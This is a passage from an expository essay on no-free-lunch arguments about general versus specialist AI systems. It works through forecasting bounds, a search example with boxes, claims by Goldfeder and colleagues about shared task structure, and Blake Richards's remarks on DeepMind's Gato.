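*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* also shows that any finite string of digits has one computable continuation that the learner will eventually master and another that it never will. So no finite test can show that a learner will cope with what comes next. Belot also argues that failures are "incomparably more common" than successes, because if any sequence is allowed, a learner masters only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. But the sizes of these sets don't determine how often a learner in our world will meet a sequence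 it can't learn.

### How much a specialist gains

The sceptics have a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. For any task and any budget of memory, energy and computing time, the best possible system built for that task alone does it at least as well as any system with the same budget that also does other things. This is true by definition, so the interesting question is how large the specialist's advantage is.

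In prediction, it can be tiny. Suppose we have 1,000 specialist forecasters and don't know which one suits the sequence we are about to see. If we mix their forecasts with equal starting weights, the bound for Solomonoff's mixture applies here too, and the total loss exceeds that of the best specialist by at most

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97 \text{ bits}$$

The loss is so small because each digit tests all 1,000 forecasters at once. If each digit ruled out half of the remaining forecasters, ten digits would be enough to find the right one.

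This bound leaves out the extra computing time needed to run 1,000 forecasters instead of one. With equal computing time, the specialist could be 1,000 times as large, and how much that helps depends on the task.

Search has no such bound, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose one of 1,000 boxes contains a coin, and each of 1,000 specialists opens a different box first. The right specialist finds the coin on its first try. A generalist who doesn't know which specialist to copy needs 500.5 tries on average, as with any needle function, because each empty box rules out only one specialist.

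The generalist can always run the 1,000 specialists in turn, so it needs at most 1,000 times as many tries as the best of them. In prediction, the generalist's total error exceeds the specialist's by only a fixed amount, but in search it can need hundreds of times as many tries.

A general player can sometimes match specialized ones without extra tries. Climber beats Descender on gentle rows of boxes and loses to it on jagged ones, but both open boxes 4 and 5 first, and their contents show which kind of row it is. A player who opens those two boxes and then acts like Climber on gentle rows and like Descender on jagged ones does as well as the better of the two on each kind. The number of extra tries a general search method needs therefore depends on how quickly it can find out what kind of problem it has.

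Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This is true if the system divides its energy equally, but it could instead spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on.

Their argument is stronger for a large but finite number of tasks, where the answer depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks needs a one-gigabyte program. If the programs share nothing, a one-gigabyte system that does all the tasks has only a megabyte for each, and the specialists will probably beat it easily. If 99% of each program is the same for every task, a system of about 11 gigabytes can do everything as well as the specialists. That is 11 times the size of one specialist, but all the specialists together need 1,000 gigabytes.

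How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but say it can also make a system worse when they compete for capacity (*negative transfer*). Their example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it develops specialized internal parts. But a single system that sends each task to the right internal specialist is still general from the user's point of view.

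Blake Richards, who works on both neuroscience and AI, had reached a similar conclusion in an interview. He noted that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones we would never want an AI system to do, and that no such proof exists for the tasks we care about. He nevertheless expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, citing DeepMind's Gato. Gato was a single network trained on many kinds of task, but it still benefited more from training within one domain than from training across all of them. This result comes from one network from 2022, so it doesn't show what larger networks would do. But it is the right kind of evidence for the dispute, because it measures how generality affects performance on tasks people want done.

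Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that general planning is intractable, because in the worst case, finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal takes an impractical amount of computing. A specialist can avoid this by handling only a restricted kind of environment. But a generalist that recognizes the kind of environment can use the same restrictions, and cases that fit no known restriction are hard for both.
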